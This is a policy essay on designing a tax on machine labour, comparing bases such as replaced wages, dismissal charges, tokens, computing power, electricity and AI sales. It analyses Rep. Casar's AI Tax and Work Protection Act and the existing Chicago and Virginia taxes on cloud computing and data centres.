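**Average wages.** The tax office could use the average wage in an occupation or industry instead of the pay of the person who left. This avoids disputes about individual workers and provides a reference wage for new firms. But an industry average changes as firms automate. Suppose a factory industry has 90 assemblers on $40,000 for every 10 engineers on $100,000, so the average wage is $46,000. If robots replace 80 of the assemblers, the average among the remaining workers is $70,000, and the charge on each robot rises by about half for the same work. Using the average for a single occupation avoids this problem, but that wage can fall as robots take over the occupation, so the charge would shrink as more people lost their jobs.

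**Profit or value added per employee.** Abbott and Bogenschneider suggested charging firms that earn a lot with few staff, which would avoid the need to value robots. A firm with $10 million in profit and a $5 million wage bill would pay more than one with the same profit and a $20 million wage bill. But firms can have high profits and few staff without automating, for example because they own a valuable patent, an oil field or a building in a good location. A firm could also look more automated than it is by hiring its cleaners through a contractor. And a firm that replaces its staff but makes no profit would pay nothing. Dallinger's levy on value added handles these cases better, but it is a broad business tax that does not single out machine work.

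The charge could be phased out over five years, falling from 100% of the lost tax to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and then ending. For the worker earning $50,000, the payments would add up to $34,410. A phase-out fits the aim of slowing automation while people adjust, but it does little for a government worried about losing wage taxes permanently.

Chand, Kostić and Reis (2020), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, tested several of these designs against the five principles governments adopted for taxing electronic commerce, which include neutrality, simplicity and fairness. They concluded that attributing income to a robot's owner breaches all five. They proposed that governments monitor jobs and revenue and, if either declined, introduce a tax earmarked for retraining workers.

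Their verdict is hard to dispute on simplicity but less convincing on neutrality, because current law is not neutral either. A charge on the robot in Gates's example makes the choice between a robot and a worker more neutral, but the choice between a robot and an ordinary machine less neutral. A government has to decide which distortion matters more.

### A single charge at dismissal

In September 2019, Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York and a candidate for president, proposed charging large companies five years of tax up front for each job they automated without providing an adequate replacement. Some accounts describe this as income tax and others as payroll tax. On Gates's $50,000 worker, five years of income tax comes to $19,100, five years of payroll tax to $38,250, and the two together to $57,350.

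The $30,000 robot saves the firm $23,825 a year, so those savings would cover even the largest of these sums in less than two and a half years. The charge would mostly deter automation that saves little. It can also be calculated from the worker's last payslip, without assigning the machine a salary, using an index or counting what the machine does each year.

However, the charge would also discourage hiring. An employer who sees a 30% chance of automating a post within a few years would treat the $57,350 charge as adding about $17,000 to the cost of filling it. Some employers would buy the machine straight away instead of hiring, while those who already have staff would keep them longer. The charge therefore protects people who have jobs partly at the expense of those looking for one.

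A government can charge for every layoff or only for those it attributes to automation. Ramzanali lists a layoff tax and a displaced worker surcharge as separate options. A tax on all layoffs avoids disputes about why workers were laid off, but it also applies to a restaurant that lays off waiters because it has lost customers.

Senator Bernie Sanders's October 2025 proposals keep the robot tax separate from dismissals. *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report he commissioned from the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, calls for a robot tax on large corporations, levied as an excise tax on the technology itself. The money would go to workers harmed by AI. The report gives no rate and does not link the tax to the wages of the people replaced. Separately, it would make firms that lay people off because of AI pay them "a substantial severance in the form of equity",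 meaning company shares. This works much like a dismissal charge, except that the worker receives the money instead of the Treasury. The report would also extend the WARN Act, which makes large employers give notice of mass layoffs, to smaller ones, and would require firms to report when automation is the reason for a layoff.

The main Democratic bills of 2026 on displaced workers also would not charge the firm for each lost job. Rep. Greg Casar announced his tax on AI use in August, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed taxes on AI and digital advertising that would fall on the largest technology companies and pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to Bramwell's *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Under either bill, the government would not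 need to establish which firm replaced which worker. The disadvantage is that an employer who automates carefully and retrains everyone faces the same tax on its AI use as one that dismisses half its staff.

### The model of unemployment insurance

The United States already has a charge that rises with dismissals. The states largely run unemployment insurance (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*) and pay for most benefits with a tax on employers. Each employer's rate depends on its record, which many states track in an account for each firm, adding the tax it pays and subtracting the benefits its former workers draw. The lower the balance relative to the firm's payroll, the higher its rate. Abbott and Bogenschneider had this system in mind for their automation tax.

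No one has to establish whether a machine, a recession or bad management caused a dismissal for the system to work. It also charges firms for what their dismissals cost the fund. A worker who finds a new job in a week draws almost nothing, while one who draws, say, $450 a week for the usual maximum of 26 weeks costs the fund $11,700, close to a year of tax on Gates's worker.

In practice the incentive is weak, because states cap both the rates and the pay they apply to. California taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, at rates from 1.5% to 6.2%, so a firm with the worst layoff record pays only $329 more per worker per year than a firm with the best. A firm that already pays the top rate can dismiss more people without paying a higher one. Raising the caps would strengthen the incentive without creating a new tax, though firms often face the higher rates after a recession,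 when they can least afford them. The system also funds only benefits and does not replace the income and payroll tax that the worker would have gone on paying.

Senator Ron Wyden's bill of October 2026 would expand unemployment benefits, which could last for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. Longer benefits would make a long spell of unemployment cost more, which would increase what a firm owes if its state charges the benefits to its account.

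### Proving that AI caused a layoff

The best-known counts of AI layoffs rely on what employers say. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks announced job cuts and employers' stated reasons for them. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that US employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of the month's total. They blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up 160% on the same months of 2025, and for 214,218 since 2023. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 AI layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026. Challenger's total up to October was about 193,000, so the two counts differ by roughly 15,000 jobs even though both rely on companies' statements.

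Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, 1,265 in October and nearly 21,000 in November. The November jump came from announcements by a few large companies, not a comparable improvement in AI, and some of those cuts will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, gave AI as one of its reasons for a plan to cut 20% to 30% of its product supply jobs by 2030. If employers had owed five years of tax on a $50,000 wage for every cut, the October cuts would have raised about $73 million and the November cuts about $1.2 billion.

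Companies now face no charge for blaming layoffs on AI, and doing so may please investors because it sounds better than weak sales. A charge of $57,350 per job would give them a strong reason to blame the economy instead. In November, companies already attributed 25,107 job cuts to market and economic conditions, more than to any other cause, and outsiders could not easily show that a company had given a false reason. The charge would therefore make the statistics it relied on less accurate. Requiring firms to report automation layoffs, as Sanders proposes, would help only if someone checked the reports.

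Even an honest employer may not know whether AI replaced a worker. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, but no machine is doing their work. The formula for the yearly charge would count none of them, while a dismissal charge might count them all, depending on how the law defined the cause. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a proposal for the federal government to track layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. That wording would probably include the 500 and leave tax inspectors and courts to decide what counts as substantial.

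Recessions make the problem worse. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, as Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). A firm may install software in a good year, keep the staff it no longer needs, and dismiss them when sales fall two years later. The software and the recession both contribute to the dismissals, since the staff would have stayed without the software and might have stayed longer without the recession. The charge would also come due when firms were short of cash and governments were trying to prevent further layoffs.

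Total layoffs do not settle the matter either. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier, even as the share blamed on AI rose (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). AI could still have replaced many workers, but a charge would require identifying each case.

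### Jobs that firms never create

A firm can employ fewer people without dismissing anyone. Goldman's figure of 208,000 layoffs leaves out hiring freezes, posts that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. If 6% of Procter & Gamble's product supply staff left voluntarily each year and the company did not replace them, the workforce would be 22% smaller after four years, within its target. A dismissal charge would collect nothing in that case, and would give the company another reason to shrink this way.

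The evidence suggests that much of AI's effect on employment takes this form. According to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Goldman expects a "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. Its model put the net loss from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Challenger's count for 2026 averages about 12,900 a month, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, because Challenger counts announced dismissals and Goldman estimates the net change in employment, including people firms never hired.

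Young people bear much of the loss of jobs to AI. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer has no former employer to charge and no last payslip to base the charge on. The tax office can estimate how many such graduates there are, but not which firm would have hired each one.

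A yearly charge on equivalent human work could cover these missing jobs, because it would be based on what a firm's machines do rather than on whom the firm dismissed. But to collect it, the tax office would need a way to measure how much work a machine does.

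## Counting machine work in robots, computing power and tokens

To tax machine work, a tax office needs a unit it can count. Firms and their suppliers already record several possible units, such as the number of robots a firm owns, the electricity its software uses and the tokens it buys. But most units that are easy to record are poor measures of the human work that machines replace.

### Robots and the hours they run

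ISO, the body that publishes international technical standards, defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that can move about, handle objects or position them. An industrial robot must also be reprogrammable, serve more than one purpose and move along at least three axes. The International Federation of Robotics uses the industrial definition in its yearly count of the world's factory robots. The definition works well for statistics but would give strange results in tax law. A tax based on it would cover a six-jointed welding arm but not a bottling line that fills 40,000 bottles an hour, because the line has only one purpose, even though it does the work of many more people than the arm. The tax would also miss a program that answers customers' letters, since the program has no moving parts.

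The European Parliament also tried to define robots, in its robotics resolution of February 2017. It asked the Commission to write common definitions and listed the features of a "smart robot". The robot must gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, adapt its behaviour to them, have at least a minor physical body and not be alive. The ability to learn was optional. This list suits a resolution about liability, because a machine that adapts can do things its maker did not foresee. It is poorly suited to a tax, because it includes a robot lawnmower but excludes a welding arm that repeats one movement all day and has taken over a good deal of human work.

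The Parliament also wanted a register of advanced robots, but the EU never set one up, so nobody knows exactly how many robots are at work. The federation estimates the number from sales, assuming that each robot lasts 12 years.

In *On Robot Revolution and Taxation*, Marwala (2018) argues that robots are very hard to separate from other machines. A vending machine does a shopkeeper's job. Traffic lights replaced the people who directed traffic, and South Africans call them robots. Microsoft Word checks spelling, which companies once employed people to do. Marwala thinks it would be too cumbersome to isolate the automatic parts of Word and tax them like a person, and he concludes that taxing robots is the same as raising corporate tax. In his example, a car factory automates the jobs of 100 people who each paid $5,000 a month in tax, so the government has to collect another $500,000 a month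 from the company.

He is right that any line would be arbitrary, but tax law is full of arbitrary lines. British law charges value-added tax on chocolate-covered biscuits but not on cakes, so in 1991 a tribunal had to decide which a Jaffa Cake was. His conclusion is harder to accept, because a government cannot raise the corporate tax rate for one factory, and a general rise would also hit profitable companies that employ many people. Nor would a general rise change the choice between a worker and a machine that only just breaks even, at least while the immediate write-off cancels out the corporate tax.

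Lawmakers can avoid a general definition by naming particular machines or businesses. Ramzanali lists a separate tax on robotaxis, which a city could count by their number plates. Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI businesses. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reports that these businesses include data centres, AI services and "advanced robotics". A loose term does less harm in this bill because officials would have to classify a small number of large companies, not every machine in the country.

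Counting robots also ignores how much each one works. If Gates's factory robot ran for three shifts instead of one, it would replace three people but still count as one robot. Charging by the hour solves this. The yearly charge of $11,470 for one replaced worker, spread over a 2,000-hour working year, is about $5.74 an hour, so a firm would owe about $34,400 for a robot that ran for 6,000 hours. Factories already log these hours to plan maintenance. But hours are a poor measure of output. A firm would owe half as much for the same work if its robot welded twice as fast, so the tax would encourage firms to buy faster robots.

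Software has no obvious equivalent of a machine that is either on or off. The closest is an hour of a computer chip's time, which cloud companies already sell. But chips differ in speed even more than welding arms do.

### Computing power and electricity

Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic. A FLOP is the same on a slow chip as on a fast one. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax but concede that FLOPs may be easier to audit. Large cloud companies already record how much computing power their customers use, and whether they use it to train a model or to run one. The EU's AI Act also uses FLOPs, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵.

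However, jobs change when firms use a model, not when developers train it. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes a compute tax as a levy on training, which would discourage work that improves models and raise less money as training became more efficient. It would also fail to do most of what a machine labour tax is for. A developer would owe the full tax even if nobody bought its model, while no additional tax would be due when a bank replaced 1,000 employees with a model trained two years earlier.

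A government could instead tax the FLOPs used to run models. Irwin and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a model that writes the code for a website. If the model's developer finds a way to produce the same code with half the computation, the tax halves, although the model still displaces just as much human work.

Electricity is even easier to measure, since every data centre has a meter. In August 2026 Representative Andrea Salinas, a Democrat from Oregon, proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. According to Leddy, she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the amount Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated all US data centres used in 2023. The tax therefore seems to cover the power behind online banking, email and streamed films as well as AI. Senator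 Elizabeth Warren has also called for a tax on data centres' energy use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

Salinas's tax makes sense as a charge for the burden that data centres place on their neighbours, and she would spend the money on things like public land, housing and cleaning up hazardous waste. But electricity use is a poor guide to how many jobs machines replace. If a robot arm drew three kilowatts for 6,000 hours a year, her tax would come to $180, compared with the $34,400 in wage taxes that the three people it replaced would have paid.

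### What a token measures

AI companies already count the tokens they bill for, but they don't all use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces called tokens. The same sentence can be 20 tokens for one model and 25 for another. It can also take several times as many tokens in some languages as in English, so a fixed charge per token would tax some customers more heavily because of the language they write in. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for each family of models and each language.

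The number of tokens a task takes is also only loosely related to how much work a person would have to do. A model that reads a long contract and answers "yes" to a question about it may process 100,000 tokens and write one, while a model that composes a two-page letter writes about 1,000. Models also produce reasoning tokens as they work through a problem before answering. Customers often cannot see these, and a hard question can take many thousands of them. As with FLOPs, a developer that trained its model to reach the same answers with less reasoning would owe less under a fixed charge per token.

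Hidden tokens are also hard to audit. Only the AI company sees the whole process, so it could report fewer tokens to the tax office than it billed to its customers, or claim to have used a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company that runs the model should keep its own record and compare it with the AI company's. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model, much as Norway taxes oil at official prices instead of the prices companies report. As a last resort, auditors would get full access to the model. The researchers say nobody yet knows how to do the first two steps reliably, so for now the tax would need the full audit. The plan is weaker still when a company like Google runs its models on its own cloud, because it would keep both records.

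Even with better audits, a token tax could charge two companies the same amount when only one had replaced workers. Suppose two insurance companies each use the same model to draft 1,000 claims letters a month. At one company, the claims staff check the drafts and spend the time they save visiting customers. The other company dismisses four of its ten claims staff. Both buy the same number of tokens, so they would owe the same tax. The AI company cannot tell from its usage records which insurer dismissed staff, and a tax inspector would have to find out why each one changed its staffing, which is also what makes a charge on dismissals so difficult.

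A token tax also falls on AI that helps workers rather than replacing them, and how much this matters depends on how firms use AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic's research at the time, people mostly used AI to help with their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected use to shift towards automation within a couple of years or less. If he is right, a smaller share of a token tax will fall on AI that helps workers as time goes on. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* raises the same objection to taxing computing power, and adds that whether AI replaces or helps workers will keep changing as people find new uses for it.

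Some proposed token taxes deliberately exclude AI use in the workplace. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, accept a token tax on consumers' chatbots but would exempt sales between businesses, because taxing what firms use in production makes their products more expensive. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same exemption. They call their token tax a kind of robot tax that would restore neutrality between human and automated labour, but the exemption defeats that purpose. The insurer that dismissed four people would not pay the tax, although a person asking a chatbot for a recipe would. Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, wants a token tax on commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships, which is much closer to a tax on machine labour.

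### A percentage of the price or a fixed charge

The simplest tax base is the amount customers pay for AI. AI companies already record their revenue, and their customers keep the invoices for their own tax returns. A tax set as a percentage of the price also doesn't require a definition of a token. Senator Ron Wyden's proposal for data centres would similarly tax their operators' gross receipts.

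In the Axios interview of May 2025, Amodei made the best-known suggestion of this kind, a levy of perhaps 3% on what AI companies earn from the use of their models, which the government would collect and redistribute. He called it a token tax, but it is a tax on revenue, so an AI company that billed by the month would owe it too. He added that it was obviously not in his economic interest. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his firm would be willing to pay a token tax of 10%.

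A tax set as a percentage of the price of AI raises less for the same work each year as prices fall. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year. If a firm spends $10,000 on AI this year and the price of the same work falls at that rate, a 3% tax raises $300 this year and about $23 for the same work next year.

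Suppose the government instead sets a fixed charge per token that also raises $300 in the first year. If tokens cost $10 per million, the firm's $10,000 buys a billion of them, so the charge has to be 30 cents per million. The table assumes that the firm keeps using a billion tokens a year and that the price per token falls 13-fold.

| | Price of the work | Tax at 3% of the price | Tax at 30 cents per million tokens | Fixed charge as a share of the price |
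|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10,000 | $300 | $300 | 3% |
| After one year | $769 | $23 | $300 | 39% |
| After two years | $59 | $1.78 | $300 | 507% |
| After three years | $4.55 | $0.14 | $300 | about 6,600% |

Revenue from the percentage tax falls to almost nothing while the machine does the same work. The fixed charge keeps raising the same amount, but by the third year the firm would pay about $305 for work that costs under $5 without the tax. That is still far less than a person would cost, but many other uses of AI would not be worth $305. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, makes the same objection to a fixed tax, using a much faster fall in token prices of about 200-fold a year.

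Estimates of the fall vary with the task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics questions and 3.23-fold a year on another. At the slower rate, the 3% tax would still raise $93 after one year, and the fixed charge would be about 10% of the price.

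The table also simplifies how AI gets cheaper. If the whole saving came from models that need fewer tokens, the fixed charge would drop to $23 as well. Firms also seldom buy the same work year after year, and often spend the savings on more AI or a better model. The firm in the example would still pay $300 in percentage tax if it used 13 times as much AI, and demand for AI as a whole remains strong. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue from a percentage tax could therefore grow quickly even as the tax on each replaced job shrank.

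Equal treatment depends on the tax collected on each job. If the $10,000 of AI work replaced Gates's $50,000 worker, the government would lose $11,470 in wage taxes and collect $300. To recover all of the lost wage tax, it would need a tax of 115% of the price in the first year and about 1,490% in the second, so any rate Congress set would soon be wrong.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOPs because a model that becomes twice as efficient still produces the same number of tokens, so the tax stays constant. That holds for a fixed charge per token, but their tax is a percentage of the billed price. If the efficient model costs half as much to use, the tax halves too.

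A government could adjust the fixed charge every year. If it lowered the charge in step with token prices, the charge would in effect be a percentage tax. If it tied the charge to wages instead, officials would have to decide how many tokens equal an hour of human work, and the answer would change with every new model.

### Rep. Greg Casar's bill

The most detailed token tax in Congress is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, which Casar introduced on 6 August 2026 with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), his magazine article from that May, proposed measuring both tokens and the computing power used to train and run models, so that companies could not game the token count. It also proposed a higher rate for big corporations than for individual users. The August bill uses revenue instead of computing power.

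PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of its provisions, describes an annual excise tax on companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. Some research and nonprofit uses are exempt. Each company works out two amounts and pays the larger:

token amount = fair market value of the tokens it processed × 2%

transaction amount = payments for its AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies × 3%

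Both percentages apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and both go up if it rises above that.

The bill's official purpose is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage", but both calculations take a percentage of a value rather than a fixed sum per token. The tax on a given piece of work would therefore shrink as AI got cheaper. A company that sells all its tokens at the market price would always pay the 3% tax on its transactions, because that is more than 2% of their value. The token calculation matters only when a company takes in less than two-thirds of what its tokens are worth, as these three hypothetical companies show.

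| Company | Value of tokens processed | AI revenue | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells every token at the market price | $100 million | $100 million | $2 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Gives half its tokens away in a free chatbot | $100 million | $50 million | $2 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Sells expensive subscriptions that customers barely use | $100 million | $200 million | $2 million | $6 million | $6 million |

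In an interview with the New York Times newsletter DealBook, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said the tax took the higher of the two amounts to keep companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token". Under a fixed charge per token, a company could double the size of its tokens and halve its bill. This is less of a risk with a tax on value, because each larger token would be worth about twice as much and the total value would stay about the same. The weak point is more likely to be the "fair market value" of tokens that a company gives away or uses itself, since there is no sale to show what they are worth.

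For open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, the bill taxes the company that deploys the model. According to Rep. Greg Casar, that company would pay only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This is the only part of the bill that separates replacing workers from helping them, and someone would have to prove why a company's wage costs fell. Oddly, the insurer that kept its staff would owe nothing if it used an open-weight model, but the tax would apply to both insurers if they bought a model from a large AI company.

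The unemployment trigger uses the U-4 rate, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. This makes sense if AI makes it harder for graduates to find a first job, because some of them will stop looking. But U-4 rises in every recession. If banks failed and unemployment passed 5%, the tax on AI would rise even if AI had replaced nobody. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might cover a severe recession. But suspending it would cut off the money just as people needed the jobs.

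All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. Casar took the idea from the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. The new agency would give competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, colleges and nonprofits to create jobs in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time, which the bill defines as at least 30 hours a week, and come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A human would have to perform each job's main duties. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could pay for training.

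Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says the tax will raise little revenue if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. That is true only if AI also sells badly. A model that made workers more productive without replacing any could still bring in enormous sales, and the 3% tax would apply to all those sales.

### Human-equivalent hours and tasks

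A better base for a machine labour tax would be the time a person would have needed to do the same work. Researchers have begun to measure AI this way. METR, which evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the length of task that a model can complete. Its main figure is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, so a model with an eight-hour score still fails about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work.

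These tests measure what models can do, but to tax that work a government would need to know what the models did for a particular firm. Anthropic came closer to measuring this in 2025, when it asked its model Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would have taken a person without AI. The average was about 90 minutes. At a $50,000 salary, income and payroll tax on 90 minutes of work comes to about $8.60, so a government could in principle charge that much for an average conversation.

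The tax would be based on an AI model's guess about its own work, and an AI company that owed the tax would have a strong incentive to lower that guess. As with the free translation website, much of this work might never have gone to a paid person.

Some AI companies already sell finished tasks. Intercom, which makes customer service software, charges 99 cents each time its AI agent resolves a customer's question. Buyer and seller agree on what counts as resolved, and both keep a record, so a tax office could use the same count. If a clerk earning $50,000 answered 10,000 questions a year, the lost wage tax would be about $1.15 per question, and a tax at that level would more than double the price. Intercom could avoid the tax by charging a monthly fee instead, and the tax office would again have no count of the tasks.

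Estimates of human-equivalent time could still help set policy. Suppose researchers found that the AI work sold in a year would have taken a million people, and that firms would actually have hired half of them. Congress could then choose a percentage rate to recover the wage taxes on 500,000 jobs, though it would have to revise the rate often as prices fell. Such an estimate could be wrong by a fair margin and still help set a national rate, but it is much too rough to work out what one insurance company owes.

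## Who would pay, who would bear the cost and how firms could avoid it

Suppose Congress taxes AI sales at 3%, the lower rate in Casar's bill, and an insurance company buys $100,000 of AI a year. The AI company pays the Treasury $3,000 and may raise its price to $103,000. The insurer may then charge more for its policies, accept a lower profit or give its claims staff smaller raises.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, Faivre and Cen (2026) distinguish the taxpayer, who legally owes the tax, from the remitter, who sends it to the government. For example, a shopper owes sales tax, but the shop sends it in. The choice of taxpayer determines how easily a government can collect the tax, but it often has little effect on who bears the cost.

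### Four possible taxpayers

Tax offices prefer a small number of filers who already keep good records. The numbers here are rough US figures.

| Taxpayer | Number of filers | Existing records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Dozens, if small ones are exempt | Invoices and token counts | AI that firms run themselves |
| Cloud provider or data-centre operator | Hundreds | Computing hours and electricity meters | Computers in offices and homes |
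| Firm that uses the machine | About six million employers | Payroll and purchases, but not machine work | Anything a firm does not report |
| Final customer | Over 100 million households | Almost none | Nearly everything, unless the seller collects |

If the aim is to tax machines and workers equally, the firm that uses the machine is the natural taxpayer, since it chose the machine over the worker. Faivre and Cen also consider a payroll tax on AI workers the most natural replacement for lost payroll tax revenue, but they doubt that anyone could measure an AI worker's "pay". They compare three taxes that don't require this measurement.

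A tax on AI services, charged per token or on the bill, closely tracks AI use, but it misses much of the computing used to build models and could push large firms to develop AI in-house. A tax on purchases of data-centre computing covers both training and use, but a company can avoid it by building its own data centre. An excise tax on a data centre's electricity and water covers everything done inside, whoever owns the centre. The operator pays this tax, and AI developers and users bear the cost only if the operator raises its prices. The taxes that cover more computing are therefore charged further from the firm that replaced a worker.

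### When customers pay and when workers do

For example, AI companies might sell 100 units of work a day at $10 each when the government adds a tax of $1 per unit. Who bears the tax depends on how readily buyers stop buying and sellers stop selling when the price changes.

| Situation | Lost purchases per 10-cent price rise | Withdrawn supply per 10-cent fall in what sellers keep | Customers pay | Sellers keep | Units sold |
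|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many rivals sell close to cost | 1 | 9 | $10.90 | $9.90 | 91 |
| Customers can easily switch to something else | 4 | 1 | $10.20 | $9.20 | 92 |
| Every chip is busy and no one can add more | 4 | 0 | $10.00 | $9.00 | 100 |

In the first case, sellers have almost no margin to give up, so customers pay 90 cents of the $1 tax. In the second, a higher price would drive customers away, so sellers absorb 80 cents. In the third, sellers would rather run their chips for $9 than leave them idle, so they absorb the whole tax. The split would be the same if customers sent in the tax instead of sellers.

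AI companies can probably pass on a smaller share of a tax to customers while chips are scarce than after they have built more data centres. The example also assumes that no seller is large enough to set the price. A monopolist facing the same linear demand would pass on half the tax if each extra unit cost the same to produce.

A tax on AI can also hurt workers who use it. Suppose a translation agency pays a translator $60,000 a year to correct machine drafts and spends $10,000 a year on the AI that writes them. A 10% tax on AI would add $1,000 to the agency's annual costs. If its clients would switch to a foreign competitor rather than pay more, the $1,000 has to come out of the agency's profit or the translator's pay. The same tax would help a translator whom the software was about to replace.

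Bruegel's *Taxing robots?* (2017) summarises the economist Tyler Cowen's comparison of a robot tax with a wage subsidy, part of which employers may keep. Cowen argued that the tax helps workers most when firms readily give up robots as their price rises but respond less to the price of labour. He expected that difference to shrink as robots and workers became better substitutes for each other, which is also when most people would want the tax to work.

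### Chicago's tax on cloud computing

Chicago has taxed rented computer time since 1974, under a tax on leased property that also covers things like hired equipment. The city's 2015 bulletin *Nonpossessory Computer Leases* explains how the tax applies to software and computing power that customers use over the internet. The customer owes the tax and the provider must collect it. If the provider has too little connection with Chicago for the city to require this, the customer must pay the city directly.

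Chicago taxed most cloud products at 5.25% in 2016. The rate rose from 11% to 15% on 1 January 2026, according to EY (2026), and cannot rise again before 2028. The Illinois Policy Institute, which opposes the tax, lists ChatGPT and Amazon Web Services among the taxed services in *Using Microsoft, Salesforce, ChatGPT will cost more under Johnson’s Cloud Tax*. The mayor first proposed a 14% rate, which the city expected to raise $1.1 billion a year. The Better Government Association's *2026 preliminary budget overview* (2025) put the revenue increase from that proposal at $334 million, or 40.8%.

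One city already taxes AI subscriptions at 15%, five times the 3% rate in Casar's bill, and it didn't have to define AI to do so. As a result, it taxes a spreadsheet program used by an accountant at the same rate as a program that replaces the accountant.

### Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity

In 2026 Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, introduced what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from 1 July 2026 until 1 July 2028. If several companies share a building, whoever holds the electricity account owes the tax, and the utility adds it to the bill as a separate line. Operators who generate their own power must report it and pay the tax on it. Facilities that mainly provide internet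 access or telecommunications are exempt.

Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year from the tax and refunds anything above that in proportion to what each operator paid. Revenue reaches the cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Beyond that point operators in effect share a fixed bill, so the industry's total tax doesn't rise as it grows. The state also subsidises the servers whose power it taxes, because it kept its sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*).

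Neither tax comes close to replacing the tax on a wage. Suppose a firm replaces Gates's $50,000 worker with $10,000 of AI, and spends that money renting chips at $2 an hour each. Each chip uses one kilowatt, including cooling.

| Tax | Yearly revenue from the machine's work |
|---|---|
| Income and payroll tax on the worker | $11,470 |
| Chicago's 15% | $1,500 |
| 3% of AI sales | $300 |
| Virginia's 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | $55 |

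### How firms could escape

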